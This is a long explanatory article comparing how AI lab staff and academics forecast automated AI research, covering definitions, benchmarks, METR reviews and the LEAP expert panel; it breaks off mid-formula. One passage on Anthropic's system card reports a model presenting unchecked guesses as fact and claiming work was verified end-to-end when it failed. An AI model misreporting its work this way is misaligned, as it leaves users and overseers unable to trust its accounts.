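# How far AI lab staff and academics still disagree about automated AI research when both forecast the same defined tasks

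## The disagreement over dates and how to measure what remains of it

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI. They choose what to investigate, design experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. AI systems already do part of this work at the companies that build the most capable models, but experts disagree about when, if ever, they will do nearly all of it. The date matters because a system able to design and train its own successor could speed up AI progress, a prospect researchers call recursive self-improvement.

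AI lab staff tend to expect automated AI research sooner than academics do. Lab staff are the research and engineering employees of companies that build frontier models, not the executives who speak for the AI industry or the industry's other workers. Academics are researchers who work or study at universities, in AI and computer science unless identified as economists. The timing gap is the difference between the dates the two groups give, or between the probabilities they assign to a given date.

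Some of that gap may exist because people define "automated AI research" differently. One person might mean a coding agent that runs the experiments a scientist assigns, while another means a laboratory with no people in it. They could name dates fifteen years apart and still agree about everything that will happen in between.

### What lab leaders have forecast

Most of the lab-side dates come from executives, and OpenAI's are the most specific. The Information reported that in an October 2025 livestream OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and ones capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a little more guarded. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called both dates "plausible" and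 said the two goals had been the "core thrust of our research program".

The intern deadline has now passed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards its 2028 goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI describes the 2028 system more loosely, as an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions.

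OpenAI's own figures show how loose the intern definition is. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). None of this contradicts the September announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and states no success rate. But an academic who thinks of an intern as someone who can work alone for an afternoon could reasonably say that OpenAI had missed its target. A time horizon would supply the missing success rate, because it is the length of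 task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

Anthropic's forecast is earlier and much broader. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from late 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make the forecast testable. On Redwood's reading, powerful AI would have to automate AI research fully or almost fully, advancing the field without human help at least as fast as people would have. Redwood also had to guess what probability Anthropic had in mind, since some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50% and others like a substantial chance of perhaps 25%. Redwood itself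 gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and proposed to count it as false if AI systems obviously fell short at the start of July 2027.

That deadline is still seven months off. In June, Anthropic's chief executive gave a later, hedged forecast. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power behind it, hold for "only a year or two longer", which means until mid-2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic has not committed to a date for recursive self-improvement. The timeline in its *When AI builds itself* labels the stage at which agents build and train models themselves "20XX?". A reader looking for Anthropic's date for automated AI research could therefore find early 2027, 2028, or no date at all. Other statements give a timeframe but no milestone. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO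 Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported a shared warning that something terrifying could happen within months, which no forecaster could score.

There is more to all this than salesmanship. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of predictions about AI against what happened. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had expected even slower progress. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, things they expected in six months took between six and 18. Those predictions concerned AI progress in general, though, and knowing which group was more accurate doesn't tell us how far the groups really disagree.

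### What published researchers answered in 2023

A common reference point for academics' views is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the invitations offered $50 for taking part and reached about 18,500 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. The team chose people by where they had published, regardless of employer. Company researchers publish in the same venues, so the sample only approximates a sample of academics.

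Each respondent got one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

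| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, including one that asked for a job likely to be among the last to go. Still, changing the question was enough to move the answer by decades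 within one population of researchers.

The effect is also smaller at the 10% level, where answers to the two questions are only ten years apart. The form of the question matters even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

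None of these headline dates is for automated AI research, though the survey did cover parts of it. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model with further training), which is a routine piece of AI research. They also forecast when "AI researcher" would become a fully automatable occupation. That date had moved earlier since a 2016 survey, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later. Somebody who asks academics about "automating AI research" could mean either of these milestones or something in between.

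The survey is now old. Its two 50% dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which were only fourteen months apart, and the field has changed a great deal since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent panel survey, from April and May 2026. The panel mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so its forecasts don't isolate the views of academics either, but its definition is much tighter. It requires a commercially available system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

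Those are conditional forecasts, which assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional dates are 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for 75%, so the unconditional date falls somewhere in the later 2050s. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it shows that leaving out the condition can shift the reported date by seven or eight years.

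### Measuring what survives

Both groups have to answer the same question before anyone can tell how much of the timing gap is real. The question needs an operational definition, which describes the milestone precisely enough that people who disagree about AI could agree on whether an AI system has met it. It also needs resolution criteria, which specify what evidence counts, who judges it and by what date. The residual gap is the part of the timing gap that remains when both groups forecast the same milestone under the same operational definition.

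The quantity to look for is then a simple ratio:

surviving share = gap under the shared definition ÷ gap when each group uses its own

In an invented example, lab staff and academics forecast when "automated AI research" will arrive, with no further explanation of the term. The median forecast is 2030 among lab staff and 2046 among academics, a gap of 16 years. When both groups are given the same operational definition, the medians become 2034 and 2040, a gap of 6 years. The surviving share is 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375, so a little over a third of the disagreement is about the future, and the rest came from the two groups having different things in mind. Lab staff moved four years later, so they had been thinking of something easier than the shared definition, while academics moved six years earlier, so they had been thinking of something harder.

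A share of 0 would mean that the whole disagreement came from differing definitions, and a share of 1 that definitions made no difference. The share can exceed 1 if loose wording had been hiding a disagreement, or be negative if the group that originally forecast earlier dates forecasts later ones for the defined tasks. When the original gap is small, the share is nearly useless because a year or two of noise in the denominator can change it drastically.

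The surviving share of the disagreement also depends on the scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same people give probabilities for 2035 of 70% against 20% under their own definitions and 55% against 30% under the shared one. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 25, so the surviving share is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the dates. Both figures are valid, but researchers have to choose the scale beforehand and keep the question format fixed, because changing the format affected the 2023 answers.

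The cleanest design would randomly assign half of the lab staff and half of the academics to the loose question and the other halves to the defined one, all in the same month and format. The researchers would also have to report the spread of answers within each group. A six-year difference between the groups means much less if academics' answers run from 2030 to 2090 than if nearly all of them fall within a few years of each other, because the disagreement within the group would then be far larger than the difference between groups. The limited evidence is mixed. Expert subgroups hardly differ in panels that put identical questions to all of them, but interviews have found a divide between lab and academic researchers.

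### Why a chief executive and a survey do not give the ratio

The gap between Amodei's forecast and the 2023 survey's depends on which survey question is used, so subtracting the dates is a poor measure of how much he and the researchers disagree. Amodei's "year or two" points to 2027 or 2028, which is about 20 years before the survey's 2047 date but nearly 90 years before the 2116 date from a different question in the same survey.

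The forecasts differ in whose views they represent as well as in their definitions. The timing gap concerns the views of lab employees, and Redwood Research points out that an official company forecast does not show that all or even most of the company's employees share it. The forecasts were also made under different degrees of publicity. Amodei's date appears in an essay that argues for binding regulation of frontier models, and OpenAI's dates are also goals that the company is spending money to reach, whereas the survey's respondents had no audience and AI Impacts released their answers without names. In addition, the statements were made years apart, and calling an outcome "plausible" is different from giving it a 50% chance. It is impossible to tell how much of the 20-year gap each of these differences produced. Even a perfectly fair subtraction would give only one of the two gaps needed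 to calculate the ratio.

If a proper comparison still shows a gap between the two groups, it has four main possible causes. Lab staff may have better information, since they work with unreleased models and see internal results that outsiders do not. The two groups may use different forecasting methods; for instance, one may extend recent trends while the other looks at how long earlier technologies took. Incentives may bias their forecasts, because lab staff may own a stake in companies that gain from high expectations and academics may have a reputation for caution to protect. Finally, people who already expected early automation may have been more likely to join a lab.

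## Writing a definition that both groups can answer

Nobody can test those explanations until lab staff and academics have answered the same question, and "When will AI automate AI research?" is too vague to ensure that they do. Whoever writes the question has to decide whether the milestone is a task or a job, which humans the AI must match, how often it must succeed, how much it may cost, where it works, who judges the result, and whether being able to do the work is enough.

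### What each choice changes

A job includes work that seldom appears on a list of tasks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic set one of its thresholds at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. It stressed that doing most of that researcher's short tasks would not be enough. Staff who had used the model thought it fell short at managing itself through a week of ambiguous work and at understanding the organisation's priorities, neither of which anyone would assign as a task. In the 2023 survey of published researchers, the forecast dates for automating tasks and for automating occupations differed by 69 years.

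Whether AI matches human performance also depends on which humans it is compared with and how long they have. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) compared AI and human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. The best AI result in early 2025 was roughly 0.6, from a system that made several attempts and kept the best. The median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and Lifland and Jurkovic put the best human's average at about 1.5. The AI was therefore far ahead of a typical expert given two hours, slightly behind one given eight, and scored less than half as much as the best. The human standard can also rise as people's AI tools improve, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute tied its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to how professionals performed in 2025.

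METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, includes a success rate in its time horizons. If a system has an 80% horizon of eight hours, it succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks. On projects that need ten such tasks in a row, where one failure can ruin the project, it will finish 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a system that succeeds at 99% of the tasks will finish about 90%. Real failure rates won't follow this calculation exactly, since a system can notice an error and try again. But a definition with no success rate, like OpenAI's for a research intern, could describe either system.

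Limits on cost vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute lets the AI cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The "superhuman coder", a milestone Lifland and Jurkovic defined for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, has to be 30 times faster than the best human researchers and cost a thirtieth as much. The permitted costs therefore differ by a factor of about 150. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated that going from human cost and speed to the superhuman standard would take another six or seven months of AI progress at its 2024 pace. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months.

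The same four people estimated how long it would take to get from a clean test to a company's own codebase, one complication at a time. They started from a system that had scored 1.5 on RE-Bench. The table gives their median estimates, again in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Added difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
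| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of a frontier company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The FutureSearch forecasters were the most optimistic about longer tasks in a clean setting. On the other four rows, their medians add up to about 34 months, against 12 for Lifland and 8 for Jurkovic. Adding medians is crude, and the ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for working without tests, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. Still, a question limited to the clean setting would have missed the main disagreement between these forecasters and got its direction wrong. Four people are not a sample of lab staff or academics, but the same error could easily occur with those groups.

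The judge of whether AI has met a definition might be a computer program, a reviewer, a panel or the company itself. METR's published time horizons are easy to check. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, after METR had added an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide whether AGI has been reached. In April, Anthropic let its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks, decide whether Mythos Preview could replace its researchers. The company conceded that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this decision "legible", so academics might well refuse to make a forecast that depends on it.

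The last choice is whether to define the milestone by capability or adoption. A lab may have a system that could replace its researchers without having replaced any of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition falls between the two because it requires the system to be commercially available, so an automated researcher that a lab kept to itself wouldn't count. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal.

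Many people are worried about faster AI progress, which is different from both capability and adoption. Anthropic expects that researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to double the pace, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. But progress could speed up a great deal without full automation. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR described AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans still choose the overall direction. Someone forecasting when human researchers will no longer be needed would say that this milestone hadn't been reached, even if AI were improving very quickly.

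### Existing definitions side by side

"AI systems for AI R&D automation" has two meanings in the literature. The earlier definition covers systems that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Field and colleagues took the term from that definition, but for their interviews they broadened it to systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", because they wanted to hear what interviewees had in mind without leading them.

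AI has arguably already met the looser definition. In February the median respondent to a survey of Anthropic staff said Opus 4.6 had made them 100% more productive, which sounds like a meaningful contribution. But AI has not met the stricter definition, since in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the underlying model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers.

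| Definition | What the AI has to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D automation, strict | Be able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading company | Success rate, cost and judge |
| AI R&D automation, loose | Be able to contribute meaningfully to frontier development | How much is "meaningful", and nearly everything else |
| Superhuman coder | On 5% of a company's computing budget, run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Who judges, and who decides which experiments to run |
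| Automated Coder | Be so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | How to observe a choice that no company has to make |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Succeed at 80% of software tasks of a given length | What length would amount to automating research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | How reliable it must be, and what evidence should persuade the panel |
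| Anthropic's current threshold | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | How an outsider could check either |

The superhuman coder has the most exact definition and is perhaps the hardest for an academic to assess. The definition depends on a company's computing budget, the number of its research engineers and the speed of the best one, none of which an outsider is likely to know. It covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least the research judgement of a median frontier researcher, but the definition does not require this.

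Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's later and somewhat weaker milestone, replaces that arithmetic with whether an executive would rather give up the engineers or the AI. The advantage is that the executive has to weigh quality, cost and knowledge of the codebase together, but a professor would have to guess what the executive would choose.

METR's measure has the opposite problem. Anyone can look up the current time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's, using the same definition, was six weeks, an 80-fold difference. At their central estimate of the trend, in which the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, going from six weeks to ten years would take about 28 months. Much of Lifland's ten years allowed for the difference between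 METR's tasks and real work, on which a six-month horizon would be enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute words its definition carefully, but a footnote to its own summary describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel's dates were for a harder milestone than the one it forecast.

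### Precise questions about the wrong event

A concrete test is easier to score than a broad claim about automated research, but passing it may not be what anyone cares about. METR measured this problem for ordinary coding in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system proposes a change to the code (a pull request, or PR), and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. In real projects, maintainers also have to accept the change before it goes into the main version.

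METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR rescaled the AI results. For example, a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

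Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Some worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which automated tests cannot detect.

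The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The models are also old, and the original human changes averaged only about 17 lines. METR found that the maintainers' verdicts had improved more slowly than the test scores, but this result nearly disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best at their release. A forecasting definition needs to specify which test counts, because "AI passes 90% of SWE-bench Verified" would have come true earlier than "maintainers accept 90% of AI changes as readily as human ones", even though the two predictions look the same.

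Automated tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI pointed out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found little sign of this in its own sample. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem.

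A high score on Anthropic's tests is now almost no evidence that a model can automate research. Its staff built a set of AI research tasks to show that a model was still well short of doing so. One task asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on the whole set, yet it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

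Anthropic now relies mainly on what happens when its own staff use a model for their work. Its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 examined 886 everyday uses and found 41 cases of the model presenting an unchecked guess as fact and 16 of it reporting work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one case, the model rebuilt a revenue report and said it had verified it "end-to-end", but the report failed when the user ran it immediately afterward. Evidence like this is much closer to what people mean by replacing a researcher, but only Anthropic can collect it.

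### One question, several readings in one company

Asking experts directly avoids the faults of a benchmark, but colleagues at the same company may still interpret the same wording differently. For the February system card, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Opus 4.6. It asked whether three months of better tooling and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work) had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

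Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, down from five.

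METR reviewed the survey and disputed the count of zero. One of the five had never directly answered the clarified question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one unclear. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure on respondents. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested a more capable model, so the follow-up could lower the count but had almost no way to raise it. Anthropic did not check whether any of the other eleven had been thinking of a harder threshold than the one it intended, and some of them may have been.

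The survey's wording also caused problems. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which covered anything below 50%, so a person who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have ticked the same box. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and the option to enter any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of other evidence.

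Anthropic repeated the exercise in April with 18 staff and Mythos Preview. One person thought the company already had a drop-in replacement, and four saw a 50% chance of one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers too, but did not hold any. At most five of the 18 (28%) gave one of the more bullish answers, compared with 31% in February before the follow-up. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so the raw answers seem a poor guide to what had changed, though the samples are too small to be sure.

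These surveys covered one company and no academics, so they don't measure the timing gap. They do show that people with the same employer, considering the same model and reading the same sentence, can be forecasting different things. A professor who has never seen how an entry-level researcher at Anthropic spends the week has to make even more assumptions. Citing a company's threshold by name doesn't solve the problem, because the company can change it. By April, Anthropic had moved from replacing one entry-level researcher to replacing its whole research staff or dramatically speeding up progress. Anyone who had agreed in February to settle a bet by "Anthropic's threshold for automated research" would have ended up betting on something else.

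### Turning the phrase into a question

Suppose a lab engineer and a professor want to forecast when AI will automate AI research. If they define this as "an AI system can do AI research as well as a human", the engineer pictures a month of work in the company's codebase, while the professor pictures an original idea that becomes a paper. So they define the task as completing research projects that start with a written question and end with working code, results and a conclusion. Each project should take an experienced researcher about a month, which is long enough for it to go wrong in ways that a benchmark would miss.

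Next, the definition needs a human comparison. Hardly anyone at a frontier company now works without AI, so the researchers in the comparison use their normal AI tools. The comparison then measures how much the person still adds, which is close to what "automate" means. A lottery assigns projects to the AI or to the researchers, so that the company can't give the AI only the easy ones.

The engineer and the professor require reviewers to accept the AI's projects at least 80% as often as the human ones. An absolute success rate would be a mistake, because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that had already passed a real review. If reviewers accept 68 of 100 human projects, they must accept at least 55 of 100 from the AI. The AI and the humans each get one round of comments and a chance to revise, because METR's models didn't. The engineer and the professor also borrow the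 cost limit of five times the human equivalent.

The professor won't accept the company as sole judge, and the engineer doubts that outsiders could assess work in an unfamiliar codebase. They agree on panels of three: a company researcher from another team, an academic who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and someone from an independent testing organisation. The company may redact technical details but has no power to block the verdict. That condition needs writing down, because Anthropic had a general right to veto the publication of METR's review, although it didn't use it. The question now reads:

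> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system at a listed frontier company pass this trial? The company writes 200 briefs for research projects that would each take an experienced researcher about a month. A lottery assigns 100 to the AI system and 100 to researchers with their usual AI tools. Both work in the company's own codebase and may revise once after comments. No human helps the AI system in any other way, and it costs at most five times as much as the researchers. Panels that do not know who did the work accept the AI system's projects at least 80% as often as the researchers'.

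Both could put a probability on that, but it has weaknesses. With 100 projects on each side, chance alone could shift the difference in acceptance rates by about 13 percentage points either way, so a near miss would mean little. A company might also have a system that could pass but never run the trial, so the question needs a fallback, such as a vote by equal numbers of lab engineers and academics on whether any system would have passed. That vote would bring back some of the subjectivity they were trying to remove.

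The trial's biggest omission is deciding what is worth investigating. People still write the briefs, so an AI system could pass while humans made all of those decisions, as in METR's example of automated execution under human direction. Including those decisions would make the trial much harder to score, because it can take years to find out whether a research direction was good. It is better to ask for a separate forecast about choosing projects, because a combined question would hide cases where lab staff and academics agree about execution but disagree about direction.

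Before collecting forecasts, the researchers running the survey should check that people in both groups have understood the trial. They could describe a few borderline cases and ask whether each would count, such as a system that passes at six times the human cost or one that needs an engineer to restart it every few days. Anyone who gets a case wrong should see the rule again before forecasting, whether their other answers suggest an early or a late date.

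## Panels that put identical questions to industry staff and academics

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has been putting identical, carefully defined questions to people in the AI industry and in universities through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 2050 forecast for AGI came from this project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first three monthly surveys, or waves, and found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry staff and those of computer scientists.

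This is limited evidence that the timing gap nearly disappears when everyone answers the same question. Most of the panel's industry members do not work at frontier labs, the groups are small enough for a sizeable gap to go unnoticed, and the questions have little to do with automating AI research.

### How the panel works

Each wave has five or six questions, with background figures and resolution criteria. Experts answer with a probability, a single estimate or a range. For instance, they forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%. Experts also gave a low and a high figure, with a one-in-four chance that the true value would fall below the low figure and the same chance that it would exceed the high one. The median low figure was 9% and the median high figure was 28%.

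The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year's participation and adds prizes for accuracy, so they have some reason to give their honest best guess. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Everyone answers identically worded questions in the same format and within the same few weeks, which removes several of the differences that distort comparisons between a chief executive's essay and a survey of researchers.

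LEAP has no loosely worded versions of its questions, so it can measure how far industry staff and academics disagree when they share a definition, but not what share of their disagreement under looser wording remains.

LEAP's questions were carefully worded, but respondents still interpreted some of them differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons after finding substantial misunderstandings. Another question asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Respondents who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI. Those who gave low probabilities tended to read the phrase more strictly, and one noted that the criteria required a contribution that people probably could not have produced without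 AI. Many of the low forecasters also noted that a prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published, although this rule doesn't affect when AI finds a proof. Some of the disagreement about dates therefore came from different interpretations of the question.

### Who represents industry and who represents academia

Of the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three waves, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were AI industry employees, 68 were economists and 119 were policy researchers. Some of the computer scientists were not academics, and most of the industry employees did not work at AI labs.

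| | Industry employees | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 76 | 76 |
| Closest match to lab staff or academics | 20 who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Everyone else | 21 with ties to other leading AI companies, major models or heavily funded start-ups, and 35 who came through other routes | 35, including doctoral students, postdocs and researchers at non-academic institutes |

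The 20 people are spread across five companies, an average of four per company. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so even these 20 are only an approximate sample of lab staff. The institute does classify people by their current employer, which suits the comparison because a well-cited computer scientist who has moved to a lab counts as industry.

Industry staff were the least likely to take part. The institute listed 1,640 of them, and 57 joined (3.5%), compared with 61 of the 719 computer scientists it listed (8.5%). The industry category reached 76 partly because some people on other lists turned out to work in industry and partly because participants recommended colleagues. Employees of the labs whose models took the most computing power to train made up 18% of the people the institute wanted to represent, but only 8% of respondents.

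Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some respondents more weight than others, which raised the labs' share to 16%. The panel's overall forecasts hardly moved, but this offers limited reassurance because the adjustment could not have moved them much. Even if every lab employee on the panel had given a forecast above the median, doubling their share from 8% to 16% would have shifted the panel's median only from about the 54th to the 60th percentile of everyone else's forecasts. The statistical tests that compare one category with another also do not use the weights.

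The panel also overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about advanced AI. They were 28% of respondents and 14% of the target population. If they tend to think alike wherever they work, their presence in several categories could make those categories look more similar than the professions they represent. The weights correct for this too, but again not in the tests between categories.

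### Thirty-two differences out of 408

Murphy and colleagues compared the categories on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly implies faster AI progress. These came from 14 questions, many of which covered several years or several points in each expert's range. Four categories make six pairs, giving 408 comparisons. The two categories differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 of these, or 7.8%. Murphy and colleagues considered this similar to what chance would produce, and wrote that it "raises questions about popular narratives" in which economists are sceptical about AI and AI company employees are optimistic.

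Chance would produce about 20 significant results (408 × 0.05). If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more slightly less than 1% of the time, and the result would be evidence that some of the categories differ. But the comparisons overlap heavily. An expert with a high central forecast for 2030 will usually also have a high upper figure for that year. Each category also appears in three of the six pairs, so one unusual group could account for a cluster of significant results. If the 408 comparisons contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, chance would produce 32 or more about one time in ten. The total is compatible with either no real differences between the categories or a few.

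Only 68 of the 408 comparisons are between industry staff and computer scientists. The other 340 involve economists or policy researchers and don't bear directly on the timing gap. Three or four of the 68 would be significant by chance. Across all 408 comparisons, 32 were significant, so anywhere from none to nearly half of the 68 could be.

The Forecasting Research Institute has described the results by category for some questions. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that all categories of experts gave broadly similar answers about the Millennium Prize Problems. The overall medians were a 10% chance of success by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

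Individual experts were much further apart than the categories. A quarter of them put the chance for 2040 at 30% or less, while another quarter put it at 81% or more. For the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030, the middle half of central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. Across all the questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to the uncertainty each expert expressed. Since the categories differ so little, most of that disagreement must be within them, so knowing that a forecaster works in industry is not much help in predicting their answers on the topics LEAP covered.

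### How large a gap the panel could have missed

Failing to find a difference between groups is weak evidence that they agree, unless the test would probably have detected a real difference. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between expert categories have less statistical power than those between larger groups. The loss of power depends on how many people are in each category.

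They measure the difference between two groups with Cliff's delta, which considers every possible pairing of one person from each group:

delta = (pairings in which the first group's member forecasts higher − pairings in which the second group's member forecasts higher) ÷ all pairings

Suppose three engineers give probabilities of 40%, 60% and 80%, and two professors give 30% and 60%. Of the six possible engineer–professor pairings, the engineer's forecast is higher in four, the professor's is higher in one, and one is a tie, so delta is (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to forecast higher, and a delta of 1 means that every forecast in the first group is higher than every forecast in the second.

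The smallest delta that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

2.8 × √((n + m + 1) ÷ 3nm)

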